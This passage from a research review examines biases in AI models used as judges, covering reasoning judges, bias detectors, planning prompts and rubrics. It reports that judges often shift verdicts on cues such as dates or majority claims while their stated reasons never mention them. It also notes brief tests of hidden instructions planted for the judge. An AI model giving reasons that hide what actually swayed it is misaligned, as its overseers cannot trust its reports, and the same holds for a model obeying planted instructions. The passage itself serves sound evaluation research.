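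A more recent judge combines several of these methods. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained models in three stages:

1. The judge learns to follow a rubric and write its reasoning.
2. DPO teaches it to prefer sound judgments to ones swayed by features such as order, length or formatting.
3. GRPO rewards it when its pointwise and pairwise verdicts agree.

Agreement between the two formats rose from 60.6% for the 8B base model to 65.5% for the trained judge. Yang and colleagues report that the trained judge loses only marginal performance when it gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, which is nearly 13 times faster. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the training rather than from writing out the reasoning for each verdict.

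### A separate model that checks for bias

Developers cannot retrain a closed model, but they can have another model check its verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a Reasoning-based Bias Detector to do this in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025). The detector reads the question, the responses and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis, and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The process repeats, up to a set limit, until the detector finds no bias.

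To make training data, the researchers compared verdicts on original and altered questions. They called a verdict biased if the judge was right on the original but wrong on the altered version. A stronger reasoning model then explained each case, and the researchers kept only explanations that reached the correct label. About 1,670 of these were enough to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

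They tested the 8B detector with eight judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points and consistency by 10.9. Consistency here means that the judge was right both before and after the alteration. The averages hide large differences between the biases:

| Average gain (points) | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37.2 | 26.2 |
| Majority opinion | 9.9 | 4.1 |
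| Emotional tone | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Order | – | 7.2 |

Without the length test, the average gains would be 9.2 points for accuracy and 5.7 for consistency. That test was also unusual because the correct responses to mathematics problems were bare answers of about two tokens, while the wrong ones were full worked solutions averaging 139 tokens. A judge might reasonably prefer to see some working, even if it should still notice the error.

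The detector also seems to have helped with the mathematics itself. With the detector, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the altered length test rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but its consistency reached only 44.0%. So on at least 48% of the pairs, the judge was wrong on the original version but right on the altered one after reading the detector's analysis. The paper's definition doesn't count these verdicts as biased, so in these cases the detector was correcting judgment errors rather than bias.

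Other tests also suggest that the written analysis helps. Telling GPT-4o only whether its verdict was biased raised its accuracy on the length test from 71.6% to 76.4%, while giving it the full analysis raised it to 91.2%. The researchers also trained a detector on the bias labels alone and tested it on new pairs in which the longer response was always correct. Its accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that it had learned to favor short answers. The reasoning detector remained accurate on these pairs.

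The gains were smaller on the existing benchmarks LLMBar and JudgeBench. In tests of length bias and majority-opinion bias, the 8B detector raised average accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and the 14B detector raised it by 5 to 11 points.

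## The case that reasoning brings biases of its own

A reasoning judge may resist the influence of length and formatting but still be swayed by other cues. Reasoning models learn from text in which a second thought often corrects the first, so they may trust any phrase that sounds like a second thought, even a stray one in the prompt. A long reasoning trace also gives a judge room to justify a verdict that an irrelevant cue suggested. Wang, Lou and colleagues made the fullest early case for this view by testing reasoning models alongside non-reasoning models from the same families.

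### Five judges and four cues

The two reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate R1. The other three judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B itself and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model most closely related to R1.

The judges worked on eight sets of 100 items. Four sets contained preference pairs: Emerton-DPO (varied tasks), Orca-DPO (study help), Py-DPO (Python programs) and Truthy-DPO (factual accuracy). The other four contained factual questions with ten options each, in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The researchers ran each test three times, averaged the results, and used four kinds of cue:

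- **Majority opinion:** a statement that 90% of people believe the wrong answer is better.
- **Authority:** an invented citation or professor in support of the wrong answer.
- **Position:** the correct answer in first or last place.
- **Distraction:** an irrelevant sentence about one answer, such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend."

The judges' baseline accuracy is unstable. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on unaltered Emerton-DPO pairs ranges from 54% to 70% across the four tests, and R1-70b's accuracy on unaltered history questions ranges from 31% to 75%. Small gaps between judges are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

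### Majority opinion

Wang, Lou and colleagues' results on preference pairs do not support their conclusion that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion.

| Accuracy lost (points) | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 56 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 36.5 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 44 | 35 | 12 | 20 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 36 | 30 | 19 | 32.5 |
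| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 36 | 17 | 16 | 13 | 20.5 |

R1 lost less accuracy than V3 on all four sets, and R1-70b lost less than Llama on three. The 12-point gap between the averages for R1 and V3 covers 400 pairs, so it is unlikely to be chance. The result also agrees with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that thinking made a small Qwen3 model less swayed by majority claims.

The results do support the weaker claim that reasoning is not enough to protect a judge from being swayed by majority opinion. R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO fell from 73% to 37%, well below chance. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long reasoning trace, was affected least. But giving some weight to majority opinion may be reasonable when the task is to predict which answer people prefer.

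The same cue had little effect on factual questions, where average accuracy fell by no more than 4 points in any subject. R1's largest drop was in mathematics, from 92% to 82%. The history results for both reasoning models are identical to their psychology results, probably because of a copying error.

### Authority and distraction

On preference pairs, false authority often made the judges more accurate. R1's accuracy on Emerton-DPO rose from 68% to 81% when the wrong answer had a citation. The researchers suggest that a citation makes the judge check the answer more carefully. The judge may also simply mark down an answer for having such a citation, since Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges mostly penalized invented citations.

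On factual questions, false authority did more harm, and the two reasoning models compared differently with their relatives.

| Accuracy lost (points) | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | −1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 13.8 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 19 | 2 | 32 | 26 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27 | 31 | 18 | 12 | 22.0 |
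| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 12 | 11.3 |

R1's advantage over V3 came entirely from mathematics and chemistry, where a judge can often calculate the answer itself. In history and psychology, R1 did no better than V3, and R1-70b did much worse than Llama. Reasoning seems to help against false authority mainly when the judge can check the claim.

Distraction affected both reasoning models less. When the irrelevant sentence referred to the correct answer in an Emerton-DPO pair, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points for the three non-reasoning models, 12 for R1 and 4 for R1-70b.

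### Later options and superficial reflection

Wang, Lou and colleagues link two further effects to reasoning models. The first is a preference for the later option. The table shows accuracy on preference pairs when the correct answer came first and when it came second.

| Accuracy, first / second (%) | Emerton | Orca | Py | Truthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84 / 70 | 73 / 69 | 82 / 76 | 69 / 76 |
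| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 / 93 | 59 / 91 | 61 / 93 | 59 / 79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 60 / 85 | 71 / 82 | 76 / 79 | 73 / 78 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | 61 / 72 | 73 / 68 | 81 / 86 | 62 / 71 |

Both reasoning models usually did better when the correct answer came second, but the effect was strongest in DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Its average gap was about 35 points, compared with 11 for R1 and 5 for R1-70b. Llama 3.3 offers better support for the researchers' view, because it favored the first option on Emerton-DPO (90% against 65%), while R1-70b favored the second. Training to imitate R1 may have changed the direction of the bias.

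The preference also depended on the task. On chemistry questions with ten options, V3 scored 57% when the correct answer came first and 37% when it came last. R1 scored 92% and 91% in the same positions, so its position bias nearly disappeared on questions it could solve.

The researchers suggest that because training examples usually contain long reasoning followed by a final answer, a model may treat the first option as a step in the argument and the last as its conclusion. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. They report that this pushed verdicts toward the second response, and call the effect superficial reflection bias.

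However, they ran this test only on DeepSeek models, and V3 behaved much like the reasoning models. They suggest the models' shared training data may be the cause. The effect also occurs in non-reasoning judges. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar phrase reversed 33.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts, about three times R1's rate.

### The follow-up with 17 models

Several of the same researchers extended the work to 17 models in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They placed phrases such as "let me think" between a correct first option and an incorrect second one. Ordinary models kept about 10% more of their verdicts than reasoning models did. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on preference pairs fell from 79% to 65%.

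The detailed results for 100 history questions are less clear. The phrase lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 77% to 67%, raised R1's from 77% to 81%, and barely changed GPT-4o's. The results for o1 cannot all be correct. Its accuracy fell by 6 points, so at least six verdicts must have changed, but its robustness rate of 96% means that only four did.

Guessing could also explain much of the instability in the smaller reasoning models. As the previous section showed, an unbiased judge that guesses on questions it can't answer will repeat its verdicts about as often as it is right. The 7B version of R1 was right on 53% of the unaltered questions and kept 62% of its verdicts, and the 14B version was right on 70% and kept 71%. Only o1-mini, which was right on 77% and kept 62%, was less consistent than this calculation predicts.

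A second set of tests added an argument for the wrong answer after both options. The most damaging addition was a short statement, such as "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited." Reasoning models had a robustness rate of 40% on preference pairs with this addition, compared with 60% with a longer passage that imitated reflection. The short statement is closer to an appeal to authority than to an imitation of careful thought, which suggests that text resembling reasoning is not the main problem.

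### Prompts that warn against the cues

In their original study, Wang, Lou and colleagues tested three prompts for reducing bias on Truthy-DPO and the chemistry questions. One warned against specific biases, another gave five worked examples, and the third told the judge to reflect on whether it was biased. The examples worked best against bias toward majority opinion on Truthy-DPO, where they raised average accuracy from 47% to 74%.

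But average accuracy on the unaltered pairs was only 64%, so the examples did more than remove the bias. The supposed majority always favored a wrong answer in this test, as it did in the published example. A judge could therefore improve its score by rejecting whatever the majority chose, but that strategy would fail whenever the majority was right.

The researchers also conclude that reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models, but on the chemistry questions it helped other models about as much. Under majority cues, average accuracy rose by 7.5 points for reasoning models and 7.7 for the others. Under authority cues, it rose by 15.5 and 16 points, respectively.

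### How a trace rationalizes a verdict

Wang, Lou and colleagues also examined how cues affected the reasoning traces. In one example, two answers say that Captain Corelli loves music and romance, and the prompt adds that 90% of people prefer answer A. The judge first notes that both answers contain the same facts. It then treats the majority's preference as a sign that it has missed something, reconsiders, and prefers A because it offers more context. The final verdict cites completeness, which the judge counted in A's favor only after considering the majority's preference.

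On another question, about the effects of Tsar Alexander II's emancipation of the serfs, the judge finds evidence against one option but chooses it anyway after reading that a Harvard professor supports it. The cue's influence is visible in the trace, so someone who checks the trace could spot it. These examples show how rationalization can happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

The examples in the follow-up are less convincing. Wang, Tang and colleagues argue that phrases such as "wait" make a judge more confident and less careful. They published three traces in which such a phrase came between the options. In all three, the judge chose the option before the phrase, whereas the predicted bias favors the option after it.

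A model can also give a wrong final answer when its reasoning trace supports the correct one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-32B would abandon its answers under pressure. On one set of questions, it changed its answer 12.0% of the time with thinking on and 30.1% with thinking off. When the model first changed its answer with thinking on, the trace still supported the correct answer about half the time. The experiment tested answering questions rather than judging responses.

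### Whether judges report their real grounds

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often judges mention a cue that affects them. They attached invented labels to pairs of responses, swapped the labels, and checked the verdicts and the stated reasons. The six judges, all non-reasoning models, compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

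Labeling one response as from 1950 and the other as from 2025 shifted GPT-4o's choices on the factual pairs by 30 percentage points toward the newer label, but its reasons never mentioned the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative pairs, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual pairs, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points.

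These judges gave their reasons after their verdicts, so the reasons could not have influenced the choice. The result therefore does not carry over directly to judges that reason first. It is also hard to measure whether a judge acknowledges a cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming a cue. The paper also checked a gpt-oss-20b detector of acknowledgments against human labels on 100 cases. Only 36% of the acknowledgments the detector reported were real, and it missed 69% of the real ones. With a GPT-4o detector, 80% of the reported acknowledgments were real.

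Reasoning before the verdict may not help if the judge has already seen the cue. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested judges on text summaries that had no labels, true labels, swapped labels or meaningless badges. They checked whether a label changed the explanation even when the verdict stayed the same. One prompt made the judge reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Another made the judge write notes with quotations from the source, score the summaries using only those notes, and then rank them. Because the judge could not revise its notes, it had less chance to find new reasons for a preference. The researchers report that this note-based procedure made verdicts and explanations much more stable than the other approaches.

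### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the better response for poor reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split people's explanations of their preferences into separate reasons and measured how many of these each judge also gave. The best of 19 models matched only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both reasoning models, were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons.

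In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Both models correctly preferred response B. The o3 model identified that response A exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. The o3-mini model instead credited B for its emoji and for a heading that labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters. It would probably have credited the same heading even if the advertisements had been too long.

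*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar problem by comparing judges' critiques with human ones. The 7B RM-R1 reasoning judge gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique in 44% of cases, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such mismatches were very rare in mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. A judge choosing between two responses, however, can be right half the time by guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the critiques and may have favored its own. A critique can differ from a human one and still be sound, so neither study's figures measure only bad reasoning.

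Training can target the reasons directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the usual reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching human reasons:

reward = verdict reward × reason reward

A correct verdict with no matching reasons therefore earned no reward. The match with human reasons declined when only verdicts were rewarded, but the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. It also raised accuracy by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that needs no human explanations. It compares several rationales that lead to the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the stronger ones. The share of pairs that judges got right in both orders rose by up to 14.8 points, so better supervision of reasoning appears to reduce at least one surface bias.

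### What reasoning does to the scores

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o's scores for single responses were less spread out when it wrote an explanation first, and they found the same effect in every other setting they measured. When GPT-4o had to pick the better of two RewardBench responses, explaining first cut the spread from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers think the explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, and its final judgment no longer reflects its initial uncertainty.

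Suppose a judge's reasoning favors response A in 60% of runs, and each run ends in near certainty. A single run will then give a probability close to 1 or 0, although 0.6 would describe the judge better. If a biasing feature lowers the share to 50%, comparing one run with the feature to one without it will often show no change and otherwise show a complete reversal. Developers would have to sample many runs to see the ten-point shift.

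The information lost when a judge explains itself can reduce its accuracy. When judges scored responses and the expected score was used, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it scored responses separately without an explanation. Small judges still needed explanations when they had to name a winner directly. Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without an explanation. These experiments used brief explanations written on request, so judges trained to reason may behave differently.

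*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a related problem with judges that can report conflicting evidence instead of choosing a side. The study examined the probabilities of the possible verdicts to find out whether judges had seriously considered reporting a conflict before rejecting that option. But the judges wrote their reasoning first, and their verdicts only copied decisions they had already stated. A probability near zero for "conflicting" therefore does not show that a judge never considered it.

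## What same-family comparisons show about reasoning

*Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one in each of four families of open models to test whether reasoning itself changes how a judge performs. Each cell of the table gives the non-reasoning model's accuracy first.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
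|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 89.74 → 91.18 | 84.19 → 80.48 | 76.49 → 79.00 | 81.25 → 65.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 89.31 → 91.05 | 60.40 → 79.75 | 67.71 → 79.31 | 82.50 → 67.50 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.88 → 92.01 | 74.00 → 83.87 | 59.25 → 83.07 | 81.25 → 77.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Instruct → Thinking | 88.96 → 92.90 | 79.45 → 82.42 | 64.55 → 77.55 | 80.00 → 75.00 |

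RewardBench and JudgeBench mainly measure general accuracy, and JudgeBench has harder questions in areas such as knowledge, mathematics and code. The reasoning model in every family did better on RewardBench, and three of them also did better on JudgeBench. The exception was R1, which Huang and colleagues think invents more facts on knowledge questions.

In all four families, the reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on LLMBar and worse on BiasBench, even though both benchmarks contain wrong answers that look better than the right ones.

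### Two kinds of misleading answer

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Huang and colleagues' scores match its 319 adversarial pairs. To make most of these pairs, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and found or generated a similar one. Typically, a weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger model answered the similar one, so the second response is more polished but does a different task. They kept the pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got wrong, then checked them by hand.

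Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) introduced BiasBench in *OffsetBias*. They studied the mistakes of six non-reasoning judges, identified six kinds of misleading feature, and collected or wrote 80 pairs in which the wrong response has one of these features. They also used LLMBar's method to make training data. In one training pair, the user asks for ten ways to save energy, and the polished response lists ten ways to save water. A judge that rereads the instruction can reject that response whatever its style.

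The flaw is harder to spot in a BiasBench pair where the user asks whether exercise is good for mental health. The right response simply says that regular exercise can help. The wrong one cites a 2019 study and claims that at least 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week can reduce symptoms and "even cure it". The fine-tuned judge Auto-J compared the two under seven headings, including specificity, accuracy, completeness and citation, and preferred the wrong response under all seven. It credited the citation under several headings and did not penalize the false claim of a cure.

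Huang and colleagues explain their BiasBench results in a similar way. They argue that reasoning judges tend to assess responses against a set of criteria, so a response that is long or specific can collect too much credit. A simple model shows how the same habit could produce both results. Suppose a judge notices the flaw in a share d of the wrong responses and always rejects those. When it misses the flaw, it picks the polished response with probability m. Its accuracy is then

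d + (1 − d)(1 − m)

As an invented example, suppose reasoning raises the judge's attraction to polish (m) from 0.6 to 0.9, because the judge now writes down the merits of the polished response. If the flaw is a departure from the instruction, reasoning might also raise detection of the flaw (d) from 0.3 to 0.8, and accuracy would rise from 58% to 82%. If the flaw is subtle and d stays at 0.7, accuracy would fall from 82% to 73%. Better detection on LLMBar could therefore hide a stronger attraction to polish.

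### How strong the evidence is

With 80 items, each one is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the drops on BiasBench are 13, 12, 3 and 4 items. A standard test for two proportions gives a first estimate of whether chance could explain them:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, p is their average and n is 80. For V3 and R1, the difference is 0.1625 and its standard error is 0.070, so z is 2.32.

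| | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 65 | 52 | 13 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 and QwQ | 66 | 54 | 12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65 | 62 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64 | 60 | 4 | 0.45 |

This test treats the two models' items as separate samples, although both models judged the same items. McNemar's test is more suitable because it uses only the items on which one model was right and the other wrong, but Huang and colleagues don't publish how many of these went each way. If R1 corrected 5 of V3's mistakes, for example, it must have made 18 new ones, and the p-value would be 0.01. The two small drops cannot be significant under either test. Even if the Qwen3 reasoning models corrected no mistakes and made only 3 and 4 new ones, McNemar's p-values would be 0.25 and 0.125.

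Accuracy was lower with reasoning in all four families, which adds a little evidence of an effect. If reasoning had no effect and ties were impossible, all four differences would have the same sign one time in eight. Across the families, the judges gave 260 correct verdicts out of 320 without reasoning and 228 out of 320 with it, a drop of 10 percentage points. The p-value is 0.003 if all 320 verdicts are independent, but all four families judged the same 80 items. If the families always succeeded and failed on the same items, the effective sample size would be only 80 and the p-value would be 0.14. The true p-value is probably between the two.

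*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) avoided this problem. It also compared four families on a shared set of items, but it averaged each item's four differences before testing them, so the 30 items counted as 30 observations instead of 120. The same calculation for BiasBench would need the verdicts on each item.

The gains on LLMBar are better supported. In the three Qwen families, they range from 11.6 to 23.8 points over roughly 319 pairs, far more than chance would produce. DeepSeek's gain is only 8 pairs, with a p-value of about 0.45.

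There is good evidence that R1 and QwQ did worse on BiasBench than their non-reasoning relatives, but only weak evidence that the newer Qwen3 reasoning models did. The effect may be smaller in newer models, but the difference between the older and newer families could be due to chance.

### Which items the reasoning models got wrong

Huang and colleagues give results by category for the two families with large drops. The table converts their percentages into numbers of correct verdicts.

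| BiasBench category (items) | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (17) | 15 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Concreteness (14) | 13 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Content continuation (12) | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Nested instruction (12) | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Empty reference (13) | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Familiar knowledge (12) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Length and concrete detail account for 14 of the 25 lost items, which fits the explanation about merits. But another 8 involve content continuation, where the user supplies a text with an instruction and the wrong response continues the text instead of following the instruction. These responses are much like the off-task answers in LLMBar, which reasoning should help a judge reject.

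The two benchmarks also overlap in the length category. In one item, the user asks for a short story containing the words "sailors" and "boat", and the wrong response is a long adventure that contains neither. A judge that reread the instruction would catch this failure too, so the benchmarks differ partly in degree.

BiasBench also has no version of each pair without the misleading feature, so it can't separate surface bias from judgment error, as BSR is meant to do. This matters most for R1, which also did worse than V3 on JudgeBench and in LLMBar's largest group, where it got 94 of the 134 pairs right to V3's 102. Some of R1's drop on BiasBench may therefore come from weaker judgment in general. QwQ's drop is harder to explain this way, because it beat Qwen2.5 by 19 points on JudgeBench and did better in every group of LLMBar, but still lost 12 items on BiasBench.

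Park and colleagues' choice of items is unlikely to explain the drops, because they started from the mistakes of non-reasoning judges, which should have made the test harder for those judges. They warn that people wrote some of the deceptive responses by hand and that real models may rarely produce anything similar. A judge's score on BiasBench therefore doesn't predict how often the same features will mislead it in ordinary use.

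### Reconciling the other comparisons

Two models from the same family usually differ in more than reasoning. R1 and V3 share a base model but were trained differently after that, and so were the two versions of Qwen3-30B. Jayarao and colleagues avoided this problem by switching thinking on and off in a single model, and one of their largest gains from thinking was in RewardBench's Chat Hard category. Most of that category is LLMBar pairs, so the result supports Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps with off-task answers.

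The two studies seem to conflict on length. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made verdicts more consistent when another model padded the worse response, while R1 and QwQ did worse on BiasBench's length items. The studies may differ because they used different kinds of extra text. Padding repeats or stretches what the response already says, and a judge that reads closely can dismiss it. The long adventure story has a plot, a treasure map and a dragon, which a judge can list as strengths. The studies also differ in their models and measures, and BiasBench has only 17 length items, so this explanation needs a direct test.

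Results for other cues fit the idea that reasoning helps when the judge has something definite to check. Wang, Lou and colleagues found that R1 resisted false authority better than V3 only in mathematics and chemistry, where R1 could often work out the answer. Huang and colleagues also tested responses containing hidden instructions to the judge, which a careful reader can recognize as out of place. On average, the reasoning model resisted these attacks better in three of the four families, and QwQ was the exception.

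A checkable standard can also mislead a judge that relies on it too heavily. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote weak responses to imitate a reference answer, then had judges score them with and without that reference in the prompt. Adding the reference lowered R1's accuracy by 4.5 points and V3's by 1.7. The reasoning model also lost more accuracy in the two other families, but the difference was less than a point. It remained the more accurate judge in all three families. Two of these families are the same DeepSeek and Qwen2.5 models that Huang and colleagues tested, so the studies are not fully independent evidence about reasoning.

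Kraishan's study found no reliable effect of reasoning on bias. It tested decisions rather than judging, using 30 business scenarios and six biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Each scenario had a plain version and a biasing version, and the bias score was the difference between a model's two answers, divided by the length of the answer scale. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Kraishan turned thinking on and off in the same model. The reasoning versions were slightly more biased in all four families, by an average of 0.031, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to 0.074.

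Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases either, although reasoning length varied little in some models. GPT-5.1 used about 117 reasoning tokens per answer whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios when the prompt told the model to restate every number before answering. With so few scenarios, the p-value was 0.057, but the result suggests that the content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length.

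### PlanJudge

Huang and colleagues' own remedy, PlanJudge, also directs the reasoning. The judge receives or writes an evaluation plan for the question, then follows it to compare the responses. The method relies on judges following instructions, so the researchers tested this separately. They used pairs in which one response was better overall but the other was better on a single quality, such as helpfulness. They measured how often judges that had chosen the first response switched to the second when told to consider only that quality. The reasoning model switched more often in every family. For example, QwQ switched 91.1% of the time and Qwen2.5 switched 83.2% of the time.

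PlanJudge has three versions. In one, the researchers write a plan for each type of question. In another, the model writes its own plan, which may include a reference answer. The third combines the two.

| BiasBench accuracy (%) | No plan | Researchers' plan | Model's plan | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
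| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

The combined plan raised R1's score by 26 items and nearly closed the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning models. If the plan did not give away the answers, R1 could already recognize most of these flaws but gave them too little weight.

But the handwritten plans may have revealed a good deal about which responses were correct. Huang and colleagues publish their plans for RewardBench but not for BiasBench. The RewardBench plan for ordinary chat describes the better response as comprehensive and detailed, and the worse one as "typically brief". A judge that followed this plan on BiasBench's length items would often choose the wrong response. The plan for difficult chat instead warns against "excessive irrelevant information". These plans describe what tends to win in each part of RewardBench,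 which a developer judging new responses would not know.

The published prompts for the model's own plan and the combined plan are identical. Both have a slot for the "evaluation domain", so the difference presumably lies in what the researchers put there. If they described the bias under test, the judge was given advance notice of it. The prompt for carrying out the plan also includes an instruction to ignore length. That instruction cannot explain the whole improvement, since R1 also went from 5 to 12 correct on content continuation and from 8 to 12 on nested instructions, where the wrong response answers a question inside the supplied text.

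Like JudgeBiasBench's length test, BiasBench puts the misleading feature only in the wrong response, so it cannot detect overcorrection. RewardBench is a partial check, and accuracy there rose by 0.4 to 3.4 points with the combined plan. However, the largest gains were on safety questions, where the researchers' plan explains when a refusal is right and when it is excessive. A fairer test would use plans written without knowledge of the benchmark and include pairs in which the longer or more specific response is better.

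The plans that models wrote for themselves probably better indicate what planning can achieve. With these plans, R1 and QwQ each got 13 more BiasBench items right, which brought them roughly level with the non-reasoning models in their families when those had no plan. V3's score did not change, and Qwen2.5 got six fewer items right. On LLMBar, the self-written plans added 1.6 to 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 to 10.3 for the combined plans.

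Zeng and colleagues found gains of a similar size in 2023. General rules, such as prioritizing the instruction, raised GPT-4's average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. When GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria for each question, accuracy rose to 82.0%. When it was given the rules and explained its reasoning instead, accuracy fell to 76.6%.

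## The case that rubrics and checklists reduce bias

An evaluation plan like PlanJudge's suggests what a judge should look for, but a rubric also makes the judge mark each item. When a judge gives one overall score, length or a confident tone can raise it without the judge deciding how much those features should count. A yes/no criterion instead ties credit to something the response must contain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of this claim in *Chasing the Tail*, arguing that rubrics exclude irrelevant features by design because only the listed criteria earn credit.

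For example, one medical question in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric makes the smaller dose an essential criterion, so a response that recommends all 780 mEq fails that item however well it is written. With the paper's weights, though, that response could still earn about a third of the marks by using the formula and the patient's data.

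Developers can also read a rubric and correct it. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a method that audits a judge's verdicts under a rubric, edits the rubric where the audit finds a failure, and tests the judge again.

### Training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as a training signal. They had GPT-4o write criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They gave both models a reference answer to work from. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared several rewards.

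The best reward came from a judge that read the rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. It improved the policy's results over the same kind of rating without a rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Adding up weighted criteria gave more control but was less reliable. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than using criteria written for each question, even though one of the four asked for a concise answer.

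HealthBench scores responses with rubrics written by physicians, which favors a policy trained on rubrics. GPQA-Diamond doesn't give such a policy this advantage, and the gain there was much smaller.

Another experiment separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies were trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
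|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rating with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Rating with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9 |
| Rating with a physicians' rubric | 34.8 |

Giving the judge the reference answer closed 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the plain rating and the best rubric. Much of the rubric's benefit therefore seems to come from information about the right answer, and turning that information into criteria added about four more points.

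These are gains in task performance, which could come from a less biased judge or a better-informed one. Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges directly on about 3,000 pairs, each with a good medical answer and a worse version of it. Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size. But the worse versions had missing warnings, vaguer advice or added errors, and the researchers did not try to make them look more impressive. The test shows that rubrics help a judge detect poor content, but not whether they reduce its bias toward polished answers.

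### Checklists against reward models

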